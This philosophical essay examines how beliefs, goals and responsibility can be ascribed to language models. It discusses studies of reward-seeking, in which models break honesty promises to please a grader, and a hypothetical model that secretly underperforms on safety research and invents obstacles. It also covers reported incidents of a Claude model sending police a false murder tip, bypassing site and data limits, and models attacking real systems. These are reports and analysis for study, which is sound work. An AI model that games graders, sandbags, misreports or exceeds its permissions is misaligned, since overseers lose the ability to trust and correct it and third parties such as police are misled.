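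This second test comes closer to Goldstein and Lederman's criterion. Suppose a model always waits until it is half sure before screening, although the instructions say a third. The first test is fitted to the model's habit, so it would still predict the model well. The second test uses the threshold in the instructions, so a model passes only if it does roughly what a rational agent with its beliefs would do. Of the three models Smolin and Wilder examined closely, the strongest came nearest to the stated thresholds. Weaker models often required more confidence before taking a bet than before making an equivalent decision about screening. Smolin and Wilder note that this might just be risk aversion, which people also show.

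When Smolin and Wilder used only the model's stated probability instead of the answers to all sixteen questions, they kept over 90 per cent of the predictive success for the best models, and considerably less for weak ones. But a model that can report how likely something is may be much worse at reporting why it made a choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models act as if they prioritised some features of a choice over others, but have only limited ability to say which features these are.

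Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have shown that language models really believe anything, and say that a sceptic could accept all their results. A hospital's kidney-risk calculator would do even better in their medical test, because it calculates one number and compares it with a threshold. McCarthy might be willing to ascribe one belief to the calculator. The language models are more interesting because nobody built such a number into them, and because the same equation works in both the kidney and the werewolf cases.

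The study covers only single yes-or-no questions, which are a small part of what language models now do. It also leaves out cases where a model failed to answer all sixteen questions in the required form. This hardly affected the strongest models, but it removed more than a third of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model.

### Models that bet against their own forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that models often fail to act on what they say they believe. They asked seven models how likely various future events were, then gave them a hundred dollars to bet on a prediction market. They first tested the models on a coin toss. If the coin is fair and the market puts heads at 25 per cent, you should bet on heads, and nearly all the models did. But when the models had to rely on their own forecasts of real events, none bet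 on the right side more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

Adjusting to the market price would not explain the result, though the models might have done so, since the price is evidence of what other people think. If you think an event is 60 per cent likely and learn that the market says 40, you may come down to 50, but you still have reason to bet that it will happen. If you come down to 40, you have no reason to bet. You would have reason to bet against the event only if your estimate fell below 40.

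Pal and colleagues also offered the models a search tool to use when unsure of an answer. Models tended to use it more when their confidence was low, but the connection was often weak, and some combinations of model and measure showed none. In a third experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. Some models gave up answers in which they had high confidence and stuck to others in which their confidence was low. Well-calibrated models, whose confidence matched how often they were right, were hardly more likely than others to act in line with their confidence.

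These results conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they seem to. Pal and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Smolin and Wilder found similar problems in the weaker models they tested. The two teams also counted different things as beliefs. Pal and colleagues compared each action with a confidence they had obtained separately, sometimes from a one-letter answer, whereas Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief from several answers and asked the model to reason before each one. Reasoning seems to matter, since *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models fail to revise probabilities accurately without it. The paper also reports that stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation, though the beliefs they state in different conversations often clash.

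Pal and colleagues suggest that their measures of confidence may miss whatever the models act on. One of their findings supports this. When they changed the rule for how much to bet, the models still chose the same side about 90 per cent of the time. An interpretivist who had watched only the bets might have ascribed fairly steady beliefs to the models and concluded that their statements were unreliable. Pal and colleagues also mention the alternative possibility that neither the bets nor the statements reflect any fixed confidence.

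However, poor measurement doesn't explain every failure. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in games with hidden information, models fail to make good use of their estimates even after writing them down. A game requires more than one yes-or-no answer, so Smolin and Wilder's results may not cover this case. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes another extended task, in which stated beliefs did match choices well, although the models gave too much weight to each new piece of data.

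Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied how language models' beliefs change with new evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of kidney disease, and estimates that a certain test result is four times as likely if the patient is ill. By Bayes' rule, the result should raise the odds of disease from 1 to 4 to 4 to 4, or 50 per cent, so an answer of 70 per cent would break the rule. Chen and colleagues found that some ways of giving models evidence lead to nearly correct updates and others don't. Surprisingly, the incorrect updates often led to better results, which suggests that the models' underlying assumptions about the world were wrong. In our example, the test may be stronger evidence than the model estimated, and 70 per cent may be closer to the truth.

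This doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder either, because they measured what a model believes about a case at one time, not how it would respond to new evidence. But it counts against treating the model as fully rational. If we assume that it will combine its 20 per cent and its "four times" rationally, we will wrongly predict that it will say 50 per cent.

An interpretivist can sometimes explain bad decisions by ascribing false beliefs. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) let models choose whether to attempt tasks when failure was penalized. The models chose badly because they were overconfident, but their choices were roughly rational given how likely they thought they were to succeed. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) are harder to explain. They often judged their own uncertainty well but answered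 as if mistakes carried no penalty, even when the penalties were severe. We could say that they cared more about answering than about the penalty, but we could explain any behavior if we kept adjusting the desires we ascribe to preserve the beliefs we ascribe.

### The weights, the conversation and the character

We also have to decide what to ascribe the beliefs to. A language model may hold thousands of conversations at once, and can contradict in one what it says in another. Even a fictionalist, who treats the beliefs as fictional, has to decide how many believers the fiction contains. *Where is the Mind?*, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, compares several answers.

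Chalmers objects to ascribing beliefs and desires to the model itself, meaning its architecture and the weights set in training. He argues that the model is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Ascribing them to a computer doesn't work either, because one computer may be running many conversations, and a single conversation may move between computers in New York, Texas and California from one reply to the next.

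We might therefore say that each conversation has its own believer. Beckmann and Butlin think the best candidate is the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines run it. Chalmers prefers the "thread", which can continue through a change of model. If a system answers the easy questions in a conversation with a small model and the hard ones with a larger model, that conversation is one thread but involves two virtual instances.

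Jonathan Birch thinks there is no lasting believer in a conversation with a language model. The system runs the whole model again to produce each new word or piece of a word. In his view, only the transcript and the same weights connect one run to the next, and the character we seem to be talking to is an illusion.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that each run also draws on what the model computed about earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, the run that follows the first hundred words or pieces of words has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to these earlier results, each carrying 128 numbers. But Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights determine all of these numbers, so the system could work them out again from the text if it lost them. The number of connections therefore doesn't show that anything has survived from one run to the next beyond what he already allows. Carrying the results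 forward may still matter if being the same thinker depends on how one's thoughts actually arise.

Smolin and Wilder show how to measure part of this dispute. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. We would see this if different lines of reasoning typically moved the answer by seven percentage points, and answers that followed the same reasoning still differed by about seven. They could also predict a model's decisions from the probabilities it stated after different reasoning, but usually not as well as from those it stated after the same reasoning.

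On Goldstein and Lederman's criterion, the believer should be whatever lets us predict best without dividing the system too finely, so it may differ from one belief to another. If the hospital's chatbot says that Paris is the capital of France, it will say so to everyone, and we predict just as well by ascribing the belief to the model as a whole. If a visitor has just told it that her mother has moved to another ward, we should expect only that conversation to reflect the change, so we predict better by ascribing the belief to the conversation. Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the model as a whole is too inconsistent to be the believer. They may be right, but many beliefs about France don't seem to belong to one conversation more than another.

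Beckmann and Butlin also consider the personas, or characters, that a model adopts. When researchers train a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, it may begin to behave like a villain on unrelated subjects. Other researchers have found directions in models' activations that correspond to such traits. We may therefore be able to predict a model better if we know which character it is playing than if we know only its weights. Beckmann and Butlin think that a persona, either within one conversation or carried across several, may be as good a candidate for the believer as the virtual instance. If so, when a user tells a chatbot to act as a villain, we could ascribe one set of beliefs and desires to the assistant and another to the villain. Researchers could test the idea with Smolin and Wilder's method by changing the persona as well as the reasoning.

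### Changing a belief to find out a goal

Smolin and Wilder mostly told the models what to aim for and inferred what they believed. To find out what a model wants, we can instead change what it believes and see what it does. The receptionist does something similar if she tells a colleague that the canteen is out of cake and sees whether he still goes there.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this method on models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that an automatic grader scores highly. Such a model may learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever the grader rewards. When both lead to the same behaviour, we can't tell from that behaviour which the model has learned.

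Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. They used training because a model given this information in its instructions might not have believed it, or might have guessed that it was being tested. They then gave both copies a coding task that neither could complete without breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

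The models came from different stages of OpenAI's o3 training, before any safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent if they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap between the copies had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

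Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made the model think more about honesty, because both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than before. But both sets of documents discussed honesty, so this effect alone, without any change in beliefs, can't easily explain the difference between the copies. In a separate set of coding tests, they set the grader's supposed preferences about style against those of users or developers, and again the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Training made little difference when they set users against developers, so it seems later versions cared more about the grader in particular.

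They also applied the method to gpt-oss-120b. After other training had taught the model to cheat on tests, the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. This is a useful check because we would expect a model that had learned to cheat for reward to respond more strongly to what the grader rewards.

This is much better evidence for a goal than a model's behaviour on ordinary tasks. If the model's goal is to please the grader, the two copies should differ in one direction, and if its goal is to obey the developers, they should differ in the other. But the result doesn't show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. They also expect the tendency to vary with the kind of task,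 so a model might try to please graders when it writes code but not in casual conversation. Because they tested versions without safety training, we can't assume that the o3 that people used had the same goal.

### A motive that fits

We can sometimes find a motive that explains a model's behavior very well and still not know whether it is the right one. Suppose a laboratory gives a model pairs of equally hard coding tasks, and describes one task in each pair as research on making AI safer and the other as research on making it more capable. The model does worse on the safety tasks without saying so. It abandons solutions that work and invents obstacles.

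Suppose also that the model does worst on the tasks it expresses ethical doubts about, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. It is then natural to say that the model believes the work is wrong and does not want to help. Most of us would say the same of a research assistant who behaved like this.

But the laboratory would not yet know the cause, even if it found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning. The model might, for example, have come to care more about avoiding harm. Or training might have taught it that tasks of a certain kind tend to go badly, and this might have led it both to express doubts and to give up early, without either causing the other. Davidson's distinction between having a reason to do something and doing it for that reason applies here.

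Højmark and colleagues' method might help test the ethical explanation. Researchers could train one copy of the model on documents saying that a certain kind of safety research had prevented serious harm, and another on documents saying that it had caused serious harm. If the first copy worked much harder, the ethical explanation would look much stronger. If both did equally poor work, the explanation would look doubtful, although the model might simply not have believed the documents. An explanation of this kind is also useful before anyone has tested it, because staff who suspect that a model has moral objections will look for hidden poor work on other tasks it might object to.

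### Whether researchers should use these words

Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng think researchers rely too much on human terms to describe language models. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026), they document how common these terms have become and argue that the assumptions they carry are often useful but may narrow what researchers try. For example, if we describe a model as a thinker, we may suppose that it has to reason in ordinary language or that an exam written for people is a good test of it, though neither needs to be true of a machine.

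The experiments on belief give them some support. The word "belief" suggests something that stays much the same from one conversation to the next and shows in actions as well as words. Both assumptions failed for many of the models Pal and colleagues tested. A researcher who took them for granted might ask a model how confident it was and record the answer without checking whether the model's actions matched it.

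However, researchers can use the word "belief" without making these assumptions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses terms such as "belief" and "preference" to mean only certain measurements of a model's behaviour and internal representations. Smolin and Wilder likewise say that models may form beliefs and respond to evidence quite differently from people. They wrote an equation for what a belief should do, and some models did badly by that standard. They therefore used the word to make a prediction that could have been wrong, which protects well against the habit that worries Ibrahim and Cheng.

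We could describe Højmark and colleagues' result without the word "belief" by saying that the model broke its promise more often after training on one set of documents than after training on the other. This is accurate, but it doesn't tell us what to expect if the model learns about the grader in another way, such as by finding the grading program among its files. If the documents gave the model a belief about the grader and it wants to please the grader, finding the program should have a similar effect. Friedman and Duede observe that we ascribe mental states to people partly to know what we might change to influence them. Researchers who want a model to keep its promises need to know the same about the model. If it breaks them because it believes that the grader will reward this, they could start by trying to change that belief.

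## Whether a machine explained as an agent can answer for what it does

People who ask what a machine believed and wanted when it did something wrong usually also want to know who must answer for it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out as part of a test. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields blank and sent the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page did not describe the killer.

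The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, also covers cases where its models ran commands on outside servers or bypassed restrictions on data. The company judged that all of these had minimal real-world impact.

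### What explaining the tip settled

Anthropic explained the tip by Claude's goals. It thought Claude had only been producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone, though it said this view might change. The tip's wording gives this explanation some support, because someone who wanted to mislead detectives would probably have invented a description, whereas "matching the description" is the sort of phrase people put in a sample. The blank contact fields are weaker evidence, because Claude had been instructed not to enter personal data.

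The police could object to what Claude did without knowing what it was trying to do. They objected that it had presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a homicide, which is true whatever its goal was. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), they said that technology companies must prevent their systems from doing this. They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", a complaint that can only have been meant for Anthropic. If the company concluded that Claude had meant to deceive, the police would still complain to the company, probably more strongly.

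So the explanation affects what people have to answer for, though it did not determine who had to answer. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. If Claude was filling in a specimen, the fault lay mainly in those instructions and in running the test on live websites. If it wanted to deceive detectives, better instructions might not have helped, and the engineers would have to look at how they had trained it.

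False beliefs can shift responsibility too. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes another evaluation, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes more serious incidents, in which models attacked real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and connected them to the internet.

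If a security trainee attacked a real company's website because his instructors had assured him it was a dummy, we would blame the instructors more than the trainee. We can reason about the models in the same way and put more of the blame on whoever set up the test. But ascribing the belief does not assign responsibility on its own. We also rely on a principle we already accept, that people are less to blame for what they do in ignorance if the ignorance is not their fault.

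### Blameless agents and liable owners

A two-year-old posts her father's phone through a letterbox because she wants her grandmother to have it and believes that anything put in there reaches her. That belief and desire fully explain what she did, but nobody holds her responsible. We treat a cat that opens the fridge the same way. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List counts animals as intentional agents because they represent how things are, have goals, and act on both. He denies that they can be responsible, because we can't influence them with moral reasons and they can't give us moral reasons for what they did.

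People can also be liable without any relevant belief, as the courier firm was for its late parcel. Under strict liability, which List mentions in connection with the food industry, a business has to pay for harm it causes even if it did not intend the harm and took every care. Similarly, the owner of an escaped tiger may have to pay for the harm it does, and a court need not consider what the owner or the tiger wanted.

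An ascriptivist about responsibility could answer that having to pay is not the same as being to blame. That is fair, but we also blame people for things that their beliefs and desires don't explain. We blame a signalman who dozes off and fails to notice a train, even though he didn't do so in order to achieve anything, and we would not blame a jammed signal. So perhaps a thing must have beliefs and desires for us to blame it, but they need not explain what we blame it for. This is a much weaker connection between agency and responsibility than the one Tollon proposes.

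In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility. They define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. In their view, it is a moral agent if it can do good or evil, which requires no mental states. They compare artificial agents with search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives although for them the search is only a game. We can say that the dog was the source of something good without holding it responsible. Likewise, if Claude sends a false tip, we can say that it was the source of something bad, and modify, disconnect or delete it, without holding it responsible.

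Floridi and Sanders call such a system accountable but not responsible. It isn't clear how much the word "accountable" adds, since engineers also modify or scrap a faulty lift. Their proposal has the advantage that we can judge what a machine did without first finding a person at fault, but it leaves open whom to blame.

### List's conditions for a responsible agent

List asks what more an intentional agent would need in order to be responsible. His model is the corporation, which can also act without being a human being. In his view an entity is fit to be held responsible if it meets these conditions:

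- **Moral agency.** It can judge which of its options are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** It has the control required to choose between its options.

List thinks many companies meet these conditions. A company may have an ethics committee that can decide that a plan is wrong, and procedures for stopping it. We can also challenge the company and get an answer, which makes it what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls "conversable". List sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't meet the same conditions, but he does not claim that any machine already does.

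In the case of the false tip, control and knowledge are easier to assess than moral agency. Nothing forced Claude to send the form, and the page was plainly about a real murder, though we don't know whether Claude took the form to be live. As for moral agency, a modern language model will readily say that it is wrong to send the police false information. But List also requires that this judgement affect what the model does, and some models bet against their own forecasts, so we can't assume that it will. One lapse doesn't prove that the capacity is missing, since people who believe lying is wrong still sometimes lie. To find out, researchers would have to put the model in many situations where a task conflicts with a moral judgement, and see how often it acts on the judgement.

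Being conversable also raises a difficulty about memory. If a detective had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 in October why it had sent the tip, it would not have remembered the July test. It could have read the transcript and suggested a reason, but so could Anthropic's staff. But companies are often in this position. A firm may have to answer for a decision made twenty years ago by people who have all left, and its present managers can only consult the files. Good records are therefore important. List discusses a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", a device like an aircraft's flight recorder that would let investigators reconstruct how a machine reached its decision.

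### Whether responsibility requires feeling

Some philosophers think List's conditions leave out something essential. Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that a system that feels nothing can't be morally responsible, because understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain is like. For such a system, values would be only weighted items on a list. On her view, Claude could write a moving paragraph about what a false lead does to a murdered man's family and still not understand why it matters.

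Some people have never felt physical pain because of a rare nerve condition, yet they know that stabbing someone is wrong. Véliz could reply that they have suffered in other ways and can work out the rest. That seems right, but it also shows that moral understanding can extend well beyond what a person has felt. It is hard to say how far it could extend in something that had never felt anything, since we have never met a person like that.

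Robert Sparrow, whom List quotes, has a different reason for denying that machines can be responsible: we can't punish them. We can't make a company suffer either, although we can fine it. List concludes from the case of companies that responsibility doesn't require a human mind. But Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä have argued that neither robots nor companies are morally responsible. The comparison will therefore persuade only people who already believe that a company itself can be to blame, not only the people who work in it.

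### Responsibility gaps

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. This was a responsibility gap with no machine involved. List adapts a more exact definition by Johannes Himmelreich, on which there is a gap if:

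1. something that can act, but that we don't regard as responsible, does a certain thing;
2. nobody else is fully responsible for it; and
3. a normal human being who had done it would have been responsible.

The false tip meets the first condition if Claude acted at all, probably fails the second, and plainly meets the third. List says people can be responsible for what a machine does because they operated it, authorised its use or designed it, and Anthropic did all three.

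A gap is more likely when several organisations are involved. For example, one firm might train a language model, another might build it into a delivery robot, and a hospital might supply the floor plans. Even if all of them take reasonable care, the robot might leave a blood sample beside a radiator because it has promised to fetch an urgent parcel. A porter who did this would be to blame. If we say that the robot acted, but that neither it nor anyone else is fully responsible, we have a gap. If the robot had left the sample there because a wheel jammed, it would only be an accident. In this example, ascribing agency to the robot raises a question about responsibility that would not otherwise have come up, but does not answer it.

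Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn would make such gaps in responsibility unavoidable, because their makers can't predict what they will do. But List doubts that unpredictability is enough to excuse a maker, and he seems right. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park is to blame if it bites someone, even though they couldn't predict whom it would bite. A maker who had tested a machine thoroughly and had no reason to expect that kind of harm would have a better excuse.

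When there is a gap in responsibility, the person harmed can still get a remedy. The patient whose sample spoiled needs a new test and perhaps some compensation, and insurance or strict liability can provide both. People find it hard to accept after a disaster that there may be nobody to blame, but this isn't obviously a defect in our arrangements, since we accept it when a toddler or a cat does the damage.

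### The machine as a shield

A company, like the maker of the robot striker, may want its machine to count as an agent so that the company doesn't have to pay. List warns that nobody should be able to avoid liability for a risky decision by letting a machine make the decision and then saying "the algorithm did it".

His own comparison between makers and parents could encourage this. He points out that parents shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Similarly, designing a system does not automatically make someone responsible for its conduct. But Anthropic has far more power over Claude than parents have over their adult children. It can retrain the model, inspect transcripts of what it did, and decide what it can access. After discovering these cases, the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. While a maker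 keeps this much control, the comparison does little to excuse it from responsibility.

List does not want to protect makers either. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if they, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. He would also require money or insurance to pay for any harm. Where a machine can't be made into a responsible agent, he suggests that its owner or operator might be strictly liable.

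### What courts and legislators do now

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after he had travelled, which was against the airline's policy. When he took the matter to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him, without having to decide whether the chatbot believed what it had told him.

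California has since barred this defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which was enacted in 2025 and took effect in January 2026, applies to anyone sued for harm caused by an AI system that they developed, modified or used. They may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute that it caused the harm, or argue that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault. Because the statute bars the defence without denying that such systems act autonomously, a court could accept everything an ascriptivist says about a machine's beliefs and goals and still hold the defendant liable.

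The European Union revised its rules on defective products in 2024 to cover software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They would not help the Philadelphia police, because they compensate individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, not public bodies for a misleading message.

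A machine's goals may still matter in court. An employer is often liable for what an employee does wrong in the course of the job. A reviewer of List's article suggested that an owner could likewise be liable for a machine that acts unreasonably while advancing the owner's purposes, even if nobody could reason with the machine about morals. To apply this rule, a court would have to decide what the machine was doing and for whom. Because the task was Anthropic's, its explanation that Claude was producing content for the task would then count against the company.

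Making the machine itself liable would require new law. A 2017 report for the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. The European Commission never proposed such a law. After an OpenAI agent allegedly broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, a nonprofit sued OpenAI, not the agent, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

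### Whether responsibility is ours to allocate

An ascriptivist about responsibility can take some encouragement from this. Legislators did not look for a mind in a company before deciding that it could own property and be sued, and they could decide the same about robots. If we allocate responsibility ourselves, the objection that a machine lacks some inner quality may seem irrelevant.

List answers that if a hurricane does enormous damage and hardly anyone is to blame, the hurricane doesn't become responsible just because we want somebody to be. The ascriptivist may reply that blaming a hurricane does no good, whereas fining a company makes it more careful. But this reply depends on the fact that companies can understand a penalty and change what they do. So what the candidates can do limits where we can assign responsibility.

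The false tip is awkward for anyone who explains machines by beliefs and desires and also says that the point of ascribing agency is to settle responsibility. Claude was an agent according to the explanation, because it sent the tip as part of its task. But if the agent is whoever had to answer for the tip, it was Anthropic, which did not know about it for ten weeks. We could call both agents, as we do when a shop assistant gives wrong advice and the shop pays, but Claude would then count as an agent because its goals explain what it did, and the company would still be responsible.
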